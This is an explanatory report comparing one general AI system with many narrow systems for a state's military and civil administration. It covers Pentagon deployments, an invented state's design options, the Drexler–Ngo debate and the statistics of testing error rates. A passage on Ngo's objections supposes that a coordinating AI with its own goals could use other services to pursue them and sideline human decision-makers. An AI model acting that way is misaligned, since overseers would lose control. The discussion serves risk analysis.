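# The risks of running a state's military and administration on one general AI system or on many narrow ones

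## What general and narrow deployments are, and what states use today

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) for jobs as different as spotting vehicles in satellite images and answering questions about benefits. A state can give each job to a separate, narrow system that does only that job, or give all of them to one general system that shares data, memory and permissions across the armed forces and the civil administration. Most real arrangements fall between the two.

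The choice matters because the two extremes fail in different ways. If a stand-alone system for tracking aircraft fails, air defence suffers but the state still pays pensions. If one system runs both, a single bad update could stop both at once. Separate systems have drawbacks too. Each has its own flaws and needs its own testing and maintenance, and staff end up copying information between them, which is slow and introduces mistakes.

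No government has shown that it runs its military and administration on one general system. Evidence about that design therefore comes from partial deployments, simulations and argument. Only the partial deployments are observable, and there are many more of them than there were a year ago.

### General models and broad deployments

A *narrow system* is an AI or automated system built and tested for one bounded task. Software that labels trucks in drone video is a military example. In administration, the US Department of Veterans Affairs runs a statistical model, REACH VET, that flags patients at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them.

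A *general-purpose model* is trained on broad data and can do many different tasks, including some its developers did not design it for. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are the most familiar kind. An intelligence officer might use one to summarise a week of reports and suggest what an adversary intends, while a clerk in the same ministry uses the same model to draft a travel policy.

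An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that US Army Cyber Command is building agents to fill the roles of a whole cyber protection team, including network analysis. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is also trying out agents on an administrative task, the compliance paperwork required before new software can run on military networks.

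A *function* is one job of the state that officials give wholly or partly to AI, such as air defence or welfare payments. The term refers to the job rather than the software that does it, so one model can serve twenty functions, and air defence is still one function even if it depends on five systems.

*Authority* is what a system may do without a person's approval. It has three levels: advising, preparing an action, and carrying it out. In air defence, a system that advises marks a track as hostile. One that prepares also assigns an interceptor and waits for an officer's approval. One that carries out the action fires the interceptor without waiting. In a benefits office, the three levels would be flagging a claim as suspicious, drafting the letter that stops the payment, and stopping the payment.

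A system can have more authority for some tasks than for others. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said his staff decides task by task what an agent may do alone and what a person should still check. For now, he said, a person checks all of the agents' work.

A model's generality is different from the breadth of its deployment, and much of the risk depends on the breadth of deployment. A very general model can be deployed for a narrow task. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes the Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, which answers questions about waivers and procedures from a curated set of approved guidance. Recruiters can't use it to command troops, however general the underlying model is. A deployment can also be broad without any general model, as when a state connects a dozen narrow detectors to one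 command post, where a single commander acts on all of their outputs at once.

The data an AI system can use shapes a deployment as much as the model does. At the same conference where the Army described its chatbot, Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the software company Broadcom, gave a hypothetical case. An organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. Someone then asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days. The answer shows the force's weak points, which no single document contained. Lee's employer sells security products, but the mechanism is clear, because the same model could not have produced that answer from the maintenance schedules alone.

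If an official proposes "a general model" for a ministry, an auditor still needs to know which functions it serves, which data it can read, which tools it can use and how much authority it has. The main designs (separate narrow systems, one general system, one model in separate deployments, or several suppliers) differ on these points.

### The US military

The United States is the best-documented case, partly because its officials discuss it publicly. In 2017 the Pentagon founded Project Maven to bring AI to its forces, starting with a narrow system for image recognition. The military had far more drone and satellite footage than people to watch it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Maven's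 computer-vision models reviewed the footage first and drew a box around anything that looked like a target, and a person then confirmed the label.

Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after protests by its employees. The data company Palantir took over as the main industry partner and built the Maven Smart System, which does much more than recognize images. It puts drone video, radar, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly forces and other sources on one map. By 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. A user can pick a detected target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it by distance, time and fuel, order the strike and watch the result in the same interface.

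General-purpose models arrived late in 2024, when Palantir began offering Anthropic's Claude on classified networks. According to CSIS, analysts could now question the system in ordinary language, and the model could look for patterns over time across thousands of detections made by the narrow vision models. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* adds that commanders can have the combined system list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. Such a ranking depends on judgement about the whole war, so an analyst can't check it against a picture as they can when a vision model draws a box around a truck.

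Officials credit Maven with great speed. In the war with Iran in 2026, US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) gives the department's figure of more than 2,000 within 96 hours. In earlier exercises, an Army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. None of these figures shows what share of the targets were wrong.

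Maven has also grown from about 20,000 users in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). A licence that took effect on October 1, 2026 opened it to every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves. Until then, only selected Marine units had it, on one secret network.

A second line of development began in the office. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal where soldiers, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial language models, at first only Google's Gemini. (The department has called itself the Department of War since an executive order of 2025, though Congress has not changed its legal name.) Growth was very fast:

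| Date | Reported users | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | AI users in the department |
| About two months after launch | over 1 million | unique users so far |
| May 2026 | over 1.3 million | everyone who had used the portal |
| June 2026 | over 1.6 million | everyone who had used the portal |
| September 2026 | over 2 million | users in one week |

The first figure comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, whom DefenseScoop (2026) quoted in June. In the same remarks, he said that one and a half million people use AI every day. That is probably an overstatement, because the 1.6 million users the Department of War (2026) reported that month include anyone who had used the portal at all in its first six months. The September figure is better evidence of regular use. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026)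 attributes it to a senior official. The department has more than three million personnel, so if the figure is accurate, most of them now use a general-purpose model in a given week.

On August 31, 2026, the portal added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Claude was also due to join, but a dispute over permitted uses ended that plan. All three models on the portal are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest cloud-security grade for sensitive but unclassified data. The department recommends ChatGPT Mil for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

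GenAI.mil is a fair example of general models in a confined deployment. Engineers keep the military version of ChatGPT apart from the commercial one. According to a former defence official cited in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), one agency builds the closed environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways that an attacker might get in or the model might get out. The article also cites anonymous Pentagon and OpenAI officials who said they don't want models on this portal used for combat, though this is an intention and not a technical barrier.

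The Pentagon is also bringing general models to its secret networks through separate agreements with eight companies. It announced seven of them on May 1, 2026 (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services) and added Oracle later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* commits the companies to deploying their technology at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the grades for classified work, for "lawful operational use". Some of the eight develop leading models, while others are better known for cloud computing or chips. The announcement covers fighting, intelligence and office work, but it doesn't specify which model will be used for which task.

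In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, one of seven priority projects in its January AI strategy. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, it "does not autonomously select or strike targets". In the terms above, it has authority only to advise. But commanders may find it hard to refuse advice that arrives in seconds and draws on a search no officer could repeat in the time available, and the system's formal authority doesn't determine how much a commander really decides.

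Staff elsewhere in the department are building their own agents, and by the department's count they deployed hundreds of thousands on GenAI.mil in its first five months. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official not directly involved in Agent Network says that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be close to impossible. Many of these agents presumably do small tasks such as formatting reports, but the department can't be sure of that if it can't keep track of them.

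### Civilian agencies and other states

A 2020 executive order requires federal civilian agencies in the United States to publish inventories of their AI uses, but excludes defence and intelligence. In a July 2025 report, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, counted 571 uses in the inventories of eleven agencies for 2023 and 1,110 for 2024. Uses of generative AI, which includes language models, rose from 32 to 282. About three in four uses in 2024 were therefore not generative AI, and these were mostly tools for particular tasks. The field changes quickly, and the share of general systems has very likely grown since. An inventory also counts a tool for sorting emails and a tool for screening benefit claims as one use each, so the totals indicate how widely agencies use AI but almost nothing about how serious the consequences of a failure would be.

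In China, local governments quickly adopted general models after the company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Within weeks Futian, a district of Shenzhen, announced 70 "AI employees" based on DeepSeek's models, for work such as processing documents and routing residents' requests. In October 2025 the national internet regulator and the main planning agency issued guidelines for large models in government, which encourage departments to reuse models that other departments have already deployed. Military use is harder to observe. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama, an open model from Meta, into a tool for military question-answering and intelligence work. Research papers like theirs are weak evidence of what units actually use, though they show what Chinese officers are interested in.

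The United Arab Emirates has the most sweeping civilian plans. The emirate of Abu Dhabi adopted a digital strategy for 2025 to 2027 with a budget of 13 billion dirhams, about 3.5 billion dollars. The strategy aims to automate all government processes, introduce more than 200 AI tools across public services and make Abu Dhabi the first "AI-native" government by 2027. In June 2025 the federal government also announced that an AI system would attend cabinet meetings as a non-voting adviser from January 2026. These are targets and announcements. A government can automate every process with 200 separate tools or with one, so an auditor would need the system diagrams to tell whether this is a step towards a single general system.

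### How far this is from one system

Maven comes closest to a single system in any of these cases, but it is a platform that combines narrow vision models, a language model, strike-planning software and many data feeds. A flaw in the language model would not necessarily affect the vision models. Maven is also part of a larger Pentagon effort to connect sensors and commanders across all the services, which the department describes as a set of linked capabilities and "not a single system". Government auditors found in April 2025 that the effort still had no framework to guide it.

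Even so, Maven is taking over the work of other systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September 2026 that it had already replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data, as reported in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). His office is now working to add force readiness, supply chains and budgets. The Iran war showed that planners needed to check their operations against a 90-day picture of remaining munitions, which is difficult when targeting and supply sit in different systems. Most steps towards a single system will probably be like this one, a reasonable fix for a real gap between two functions.

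GenAI.mil is growing in the same way. In June 2026 the department began moving GAMECHANGER, a specialised search tool for its policies, into the portal, starting with Gemini, so a narrow tool is becoming a feature of a general one. Stanley also wants to extend the portal to higher levels of classification, which would bring it closer to the networks where Maven runs. In October the deputy secretary ordered a pilot of AI tools for classifying documents. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, if the pilot meets its goals, the tools will become the department's single reference for all original decisions about what is secret. Every other system that handles secrets would then depend on them.

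But the Pentagon also wants to avoid depending on any one AI company, and it has put three companies' models on GenAI.mil and signed with eight firms for its classified networks. It is less clear how much separation this provides. Using several models protects mainly against faults in a particular model. If three models read the same data and have the same permissions, an error in the data reaches all three.

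Governments are combining functions within the military and within civil administration, but hardly at all between the two. The Chinese guidelines and the plans in Abu Dhabi concern civil administration. Two US examples involve both sides. The Pentagon's GenAI Task Force worked with staff from the FBI, the Coast Guard and the military to build a reporting agent for the White House's task force on the football World Cup, and the agent cut the time for a report from 20 minutes to 90 seconds. An OpenAI official has also suggested that the military could use ChatGPT Mil to plan disaster relief with civilian agencies. Neither example gives one system standing access to both military and civil records. Sharing data and permissions between the military and civil government would be a much larger step.

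The American systems described here have gained more access to data than authority to act. They mostly advise or prepare, and a person approves any strike. The clearest move towards letting AI act on its own is in network defence, where attacks can happen faster than people can respond. Through Project Griffin, the Army is seeking agents that detect malicious activity on its networks and respond to it autonomously. More than 100 companies applied, and in October 2026 the Army was about to choose the first two.

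## Describing a proposed deployment

A plan for "AI in government" is too vague to assess. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, survey the kinds of AI that armed forces use or may soon use, from software that suggests targets to software for office paperwork, and argue that an objection to one kind often doesn't apply to another. For example, a common worry about target recommendation is that officers will trust the suggestions too readily, but this has little bearing on a drone swarm that acts without an officer checking each step. Wood and his co-authors want policy-makers to say exactly which system they mean. An assessment should therefore begin with a description sheet for each function.

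### The description sheet

The sheet has five entries, and the official proposing the system should be able to complete all of them.

The first thing to describe is how bounded the task is. A task is bounded if testers can say in advance what inputs the system will receive, what outputs it may give and what counts as a mistake. Classifying radar tracks comes close to this, but advising a minister doesn't, because nobody can list the questions the minister will ask.

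Next, the official should record whether the AI has authority to advise on, prepare or carry out each task. They should also record how many outputs arrive per hour and how long a person has to check each one, because formal authority alone doesn't show how much that person actually decides.

The official then records whether staff can undo the system's actions, and how quickly. The time needed includes noticing an error as well as fixing it. A ministry can repay a benefit it stopped by mistake, but if an appeal takes six weeks, the claimant may already have lost her flat, and the repayment won't get it back.

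The fourth entry lists the components that the function shares with others, including the model and its updates, the data, the memory, the permissions, the network, the data centre and the staff who would take over if the AI failed. The data centre belongs on the list because every function that runs in it depends on its survival. Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) mentions that Iran targeted an Amazon data centre in Bahrain.

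Last, the official names everyone who can change the system's behaviour. The developer can do it with an update, an administrator by rewriting the model's standing instructions, and a clerk by editing a record that the model reads. The official also lists any supplier that can withdraw the service. According to Defense One, Anthropic officials called Palantir to ask whether the military had used their model in the US raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael of the Pentagon said the call made leaders there realise how much they depended on one software provider. He said one concern was that Anthropic might cut off access in such a situation. A description sheet would have shown them that dependence before the raid.

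### An invented state and four designs

Norland is an invented country of eight million people with a hostile neighbour. Its government wants to use AI for six functions.

| Function | What the AI does | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Air defence | Classifies aircraft and missiles on radar and assigns interceptors | Prepares; an officer approves each launch |
| Target recommendation | Ranks military targets for commanders | Advises |
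| Military logistics | Orders fuel, spare parts and munitions | Carries out routine orders |
| Welfare payments | Decides claims, and starts or stops payments | Carries out; a caseworker sees only appeals |
| Tax audits | Picks tax returns for inspectors to examine | Advises |
| Border control | Checks documents and selects travellers for questioning | Prepares; a border guard decides |

The government is considering four designs. With *separate narrow systems*, it buys six purpose-built systems, each with its own data. With *one general system*, a single general-purpose model does all six jobs, using one pool of data, one memory and one set of permissions. With *one model in separate deployments*, the same model does all six jobs, but each office has its own installation, which can read only that office's files. With *several suppliers*, air defence and border control keep narrow systems,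 developer A's general model handles target recommendation and logistics, and developer B's general model handles welfare payments and tax audits.

Authority stays the same in all four designs, so any difference between them comes from the design itself. The sheet for air defence then looks like this:

| Air defence | Separate narrow systems | One general system | One model in separate deployments | Several suppliers |
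|---|---|---|---|---|
| How bounded the task is | Tightly: the software accepts only radar tracks | Loosely: only instructions keep the model to the task | Moderately: instructions, and no access to other offices' data | Tightly, as with separate narrow systems |
| Undoing an error | Nobody can call back an interceptor; operators can correct a wrong label on the spot | The same, but a wrong label may already have reached target recommendation | The same as with narrow systems, once operators have cleared the local memory | The same as with separate narrow systems |
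| Shared components | Power and the military network | Model, updates, data, memory, permissions, data centre | Model, updates and perhaps the data centre | Power and the military network |
| Who can change its behaviour | The radar contractor and air force engineers | The developer, the central administrators and anyone who can edit the shared data | The developer and air force administrators | The radar contractor and air force engineers |

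A general-purpose model would probably be too slow to track missiles by itself, so it would run a fast tracking program as a tool and decide what to do with the results. The entries stay the same because the model still chooses which interceptor to assign.

For welfare payments the sheet changes more than one might expect:

| Welfare payments | Separate narrow systems | One general system | One model in separate deployments | Several suppliers |
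|---|---|---|---|---|
| How bounded the task is | Tightly: fixed forms and rules taken from the statute | Loosely: the model can also weigh tax, travel and military records | Moderately: free-text letters, but only from claim files | Moderately, as with separate deployments |
| Undoing an error | The ministry repays the money; the claimant may still have missed the rent | Staff must also find and correct every copy of the error in other functions | The ministry repays the money and corrects its own files | The ministry repays the money and corrects its own files |
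| Shared components | The population register and the link to the banks | Everything in the system | The register, the bank link, the model and its updates | The register, the bank link, and a model shared with tax audits |
| Who can change its behaviour | The welfare ministry and its contractor | The developer, the central administrators and anyone who can edit data for any of the six functions | The developer and the ministry's administrators | Developer B and the ministry's administrators |

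A wrong fraud flag shows how much the third row matters. Suppose the system confuses two people with the same name and stops one woman's benefit. If the welfare ministry has its own system, the mistake is in one file, and a caseworker can correct it when she appeals. If the state uses one general system, the flag may already have put her on the list for a tax audit and marked her passport for questioning by the time she appeals. Border guards could then still stop her after she wins.

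The sheets also show that the several-suppliers design is a mixture. Its air defence looks the same as in the design with separate narrow systems, but its welfare and tax offices depend on the same model. An auditor who knew only the design's name would miss this.

### Why a state would want one general system

The best reason for using one general system is that one part of the state often holds information that is useful to another. Norland's air defence officers may see an unknown aircraft approaching, while border control already holds its passenger list. The tax office may know that a benefits claimant started a job in March. The Pentagon had a similar problem in the Iran war, when its planners needed to see data on munitions stocks and targets together.

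There is also a technical argument for keeping the information in one place. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single agent keeps the whole history of a task in one memory, while several agents have to compress what they know into messages to each other and lose details in the process.

But the examples from Norland don't need a shared model. Border control could send flight numbers to the radar operators, which would settle the question of the aircraft without letting air defence read anyone's welfare file. However, someone has to think of such links beforehand.

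One general system should also cost less, since Norland would sign one contract instead of six. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton business school, makes this case to the Pentagon. It warns that hiring many small developers could use up time and money on tools that adapt less well across the organisation than a *fine-tuned* general model, which is one trained further on examples from a particular field. It still sees a place for purpose-built tools where a job demands more than general models can do. Norland would save less than the contract price suggests, because good results on one function, such as tax returns, are no evidence about another, such as missiles, and it would still have to test the model on all six.

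The Department of War expected GenAI.mil to make its workforce more efficient. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* repeats the promise of faster and more precise work on tasks from market research to supply chains. Neither gives a measurement of these gains, but staff would at least spend less time copying information between systems.

A general model can also take on tasks that nobody planned for. Suppose a river floods a third of Norland's capital. No contractor has built a flood system, and a radar classifier can't help. A general model with access to all of the state's systems could find army lorries in the logistics records, look up elderly residents in the welfare files and draft an evacuation plan within minutes.

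Norland could get most of these benefits without merging everything. Running one model in separate deployments would bring the savings from a single contract and much of the speed, and each office would have a model to help with unexpected problems. Responding to the flood would be harder, because the lorries and the addresses belong to different offices and someone would have to grant access first. That might delay the response by an hour. But a named official would have to decide to let the army see welfare records, and most citizens would probably want that requirement when there is no emergency.

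### Drexler's case for many services

Norland might also handle the flood with separate systems that work together. Eric Drexler made the general argument for this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thought AI far beyond human ability didn't have to be a single agent pursuing its own goals, which is how many researchers had pictured it.

Drexler's argument starts from what people want AI for, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or disarming an opponent. Each is a service, and no single service needs every ability. People also need a way to get new services when their needs change. But developing a service is a set of tasks (defining the function, designing, testing, deploying and improving it), and AI can do more and more of them. If a collection includes services for developing new services and for coordinating existing ones, Drexler thought, it can do anything that a general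 agent could. So he saw no compelling practical reason to build the agent. In Norland, a development service would put together a flood planner from existing tools for routes and addresses, officials would check it, and a coordinating service would connect it to the data it needed.

Drexler also thought this arrangement would be easier to control. Developers can test each component separately, reuse it once they trust it, and limit the information it receives. They can also have independent systems look for flaws in each other's proposals. He thought copies of one general agent would be poor critics of each other because they would have the same knowledge and objectives.

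He didn't claim that services would be safe. People could use them to build dangerous agents or to harm others deliberately, and interacting services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the idea with Drexler several times, published his objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thought that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

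One of Ngo's objections is that agents will do better. He expected unified agents to overtake collections of services eventually because their internal structure would be more efficient. Many complex tasks don't divide neatly into parts. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep his whole impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that understanding. An agent also doesn't need to wait while people divide up the work and check each piece. How much the delay matters depends on the function. It could be fatal when a missile gives Norland's officers minutes at most, but an extra day makes no difference to a tax audit.

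Ngo also pointed to the success of *end-to-end training*, in which developers train one network to go from raw input to final answer and let it find its own intermediate steps. Networks trained this way were already beating systems whose steps engineers had designed by hand. He thought this was because people don't understand thinking well enough to divide it up in the best way. Drexler's approach needs people to know what each service does, so if nobody can understand the best divisions, a state that insists on understandable parts will get a weaker system.

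The most important objection for Norland is that a collection of services may turn into one agent anyway. Something has to assign the work and combine the results. According to Ngo, an overseer that can do this for any task would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans. If it had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Pressure for efficiency would also push people out. A company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed such a consolidated system would be dangerous.

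An auditor can look for a program that coordinates the narrow systems. If Norland buys six narrow systems and then adds a program that gives all of them instructions, it has moved a long way towards one general system, even though the diagram still shows six separate systems. The coordinating program needs its own description sheet, and the sheets for the six systems should list it as a shared component.

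In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler reviewed his report to account for large language models. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted that this seriously weakened his claim that a unified system would be more complicated to build, though he didn't think it settled the matter. General agents also looked easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to build them. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent would be more useful or safer than a group of task-focused ones. He pointed out that developers keep adapting general models to particular jobs through fine-tuning and instructions, so a general technology can support narrow roles.

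Ngo was largely right about how developers would build capable models, since one broadly trained model now does what many hand-designed components used to do. Drexler's case for limiting each deployment still holds, but it no longer requires narrow models. Norland could follow his advice by giving every office the same general model but separate data, tools and permissions.

### Whether specialised models do better

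Specialised training greatly improves a small model's military knowledge, but it doesn't clearly make the model better than a large general one. For *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) took an open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained it further on US military doctrine and defence news. They then tested several models on 973 multiple-choice and 2,638 open-ended questions.

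| Model | Multiple choice (% correct) | Open-ended (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| The 8-billion-parameter model before defence training | 72.0 | 56.0 |
| The same model after defence training | 86.0 | 64.5 |
| A general model with 30 billion parameters | 78.1 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5, a large general model | 92.2 | 72.3 |

Defence training improved scores more than an almost fourfold increase in model size did, but GPT-5 still scored highest. Its lead may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers also used GPT-5 to remove questions with faulty answers, and it would tend to keep questions where it agreed with the answer key. Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defence company, provided most of the funding.

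*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a specialised model that came closer to GPT-5. Their company, EdgeRunner AI, tuned a 20-billion-parameter open model on 1.6 million military records and compared it with GPT-5 on four sets of questions, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The tuned model won three of the twelve tests and lost two, and the other seven were too close to call. Some of the question sets were small (the one on cyber operations had only 142 questions), so some of those seven results could hide a real difference. The company sells the model and keeps the questions secret, although it invites US military staff and civil servants to audit them. Newer general models have since overtaken the version of GPT-5 used in both comparisons.

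A model can also know doctrine and still make bad decisions. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on 136 historical military scenarios, and closed general models such as Claude Opus 4.6 made the best decisions overall. Performance collapsed when the researchers degraded 40% of the information, which is a serious problem for a tool meant for war. Models compressed to run on small devices also reasoned very unstably.

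Compression matters because the strongest argument for small military models is that they can work without a connection. In Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025), a representative of the supplier Scale AI says that he couldn't radio even his own operations centre if an enemy jammed communications, but a smaller model could run on a laptop. Sherman Williams, who invests in defence start-ups, told Defense One that a model 85% as capable that runs on a disrupted network is better than GPT-5 in a data centre that troops can't reach. Both men stand to gain from this view, but the point about networks holds. The same article quotes Andrew Markoff, a co-founder of the start-up Smack Technologies, who says that models like Claude can't do the detailed calculations of time and space needed to coordinate a large strike. The article gives no test results to support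 his claim.

The case for specialised systems may be stronger on safety than on accuracy. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *Experts worry about transparency unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that commercial models pose a much greater safety and security threat than purpose-built military ones. Based on published evaluations of four commercial models, she thought they would probably fall short of the usual defence standards for critical military uses. This is an expert's judgement, not the result of a direct comparison.

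For administrative work, the nearest evidence comes from customer service, where staff also apply written rules to people's cases. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared a single agent with a team of three built from the same model. One agent in the team planned and talked to the customer, another worked in the database and a third advised on policy. Across about 7,950 simulated conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, the team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid pairings of a model with a business, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. The main reason to use a team was to reduce wrongful changes to the database, but it made no measurable difference to their number.

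Part of the gap came from the budget. When Yang and Shi removed the limit on how much text the team could generate, the team at best matched the single agent, while typically generating 5.5 times as much text. Part of the gap may also have come from a design flaw, because the planner couldn't see the specifications of the database tools. The database agent didn't carry out about three quarters of the planner's orders for changes exactly as written. The researchers built a fix but didn't rerun the full experiment with it, so a better-designed team might have performed better.

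Dividing the work helps with some tasks. Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator performed 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. They found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. Yang and Shi had two pairings below that level, where this pattern predicts that a team would help, but the team did worse than the single agent in both.

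These experiments are evidence against splitting a single welfare claim among an eligibility agent, a payments agent and a policy agent, but not against keeping welfare payments separate from air defence, because one agent can still handle each claim from start to finish. Nobody has published a comparison of one system running six functions of a state with six systems running one each.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* notes that the US defence department has no standard, comprehensive set of AI safety tests, so better evidence will take time. Norland's welfare ministry could start on its own by having a panel recheck several thousand claims that caseworkers have already decided, and running a narrow system and a general model on the same files.

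## Estimating errors in each function

An auditor learns from the description sheet what a system does and who can change it, but not how often it makes errors. Testers should measure each function's error rate separately before anyone considers failures that several functions share.

### How many tests a claim needs

Testers take the range of inputs and the definition of a failure from the description sheet. For Norland's radar classifier, the inputs might include every aircraft and missile type in the region, up to 200 tracks at once, and some friendly aircraft with broken identification equipment. Operating conditions, such as how long the system runs continuously, also matter. In February 1991, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for over 100 hours, and a tiny timing error had grown until the radar looked for an incoming Scud missile in the wrong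 place. The missile killed 28 American soldiers. Congress's auditors found that Army officials hadn't expected anyone to run the system for so long.

Testers then run the system on cases that represent this range. If it gets through *n* trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

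Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and testers need about 47,000 trials to make the same claim. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars and found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe as American drivers.

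Safety engineers already have a scale for such claims, the Safety Integrity Levels, which they use for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reproduces the scale. The last column here applies the 3/*n* rule to the highest failure rate that each level allows.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Trials without failure to show it |
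|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

If Norland wants an error rate below 1 in 10,000 for all six functions, it needs 180,000 clean trials, or 30,000 for each. But a system with an error rate slightly above that limit has almost a 5% chance of passing, and if all six were like that, the chance that at least one would pass is about 26%. To bring that down to 5%, Norland would need about 48,000 clean trials per function, or nearly 290,000 in total.

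Each function also needs its own target error rate. Wrongly selecting a tax return for inspection may waste an inspector's afternoon, so an error rate of 1 in 100 might be acceptable, and 300 trials without an error could show it. For air defence, 1 in 10,000 is much too high, because radars observe friendly aircraft millions of times in a war. Showing a rate of 1 in a million takes three million trials without an error. Only a simulator can supply that many, and it will leave out situations its designers didn't think of.

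For welfare payments, establishing the right answers takes the most work. If a panel spends 20 minutes on each claim, 30,000 claims take 10,000 hours, or about six people working for a year. Errors in target recommendation are even harder to estimate, because analysts often never learn whether a building was what they thought it was. Norland probably couldn't collect 30,000 realistic cases with known answers, so nobody should claim an error rate of 1 in 10,000 for that function.

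The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use, however many of them there are. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate Europe. The weapon may do badly in the tropics, even though its training covered them, because the developers kept adjusting it to perform well in Europe.

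### What an update does to the tests

All of these results apply only to the version that the testers examined. If a developer changes a narrow radar classifier, Norland has to test air defence again, but it can leave welfare alone. A change to a general model can alter its behaviour on every task, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a particular task is unaffected. At 30,000 trials per function, one update costs the following:

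| Design | Functions to retest | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Separate narrow systems | 1 | 30,000 |
| One general system | 6 | 180,000 |
| One model in separate deployments | 6, unless some offices keep the old version | up to 180,000 |
| Several suppliers | 2 for a general model, 1 for a narrow system | 60,000 or 30,000 |

If the developer updates the one general system every month, Norland needs 2.16 million trials a year. It would need 360,000 for six narrow systems, each updated twice a year.

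Testers can reuse the panel's answers if the developer hasn't trained the model on those cases, so later rounds of testing mostly take computing time. Norland could also retest less often by freezing the model for a year, but it would then go without improvements and security fixes. Most governments would be tempted to run a much smaller set of tests after each update. That may be sensible for tax audits, but officials should then stop quoting the original failure rate.

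Testing can expose an unreliable system far more easily than it can show that a system is reliable. A system that fails once in 100 cases has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. A government that can't run 30,000 trials can still run 300, and far fewer would have revealed several of the worst failures of automated systems in government.

### Patriot in 2003

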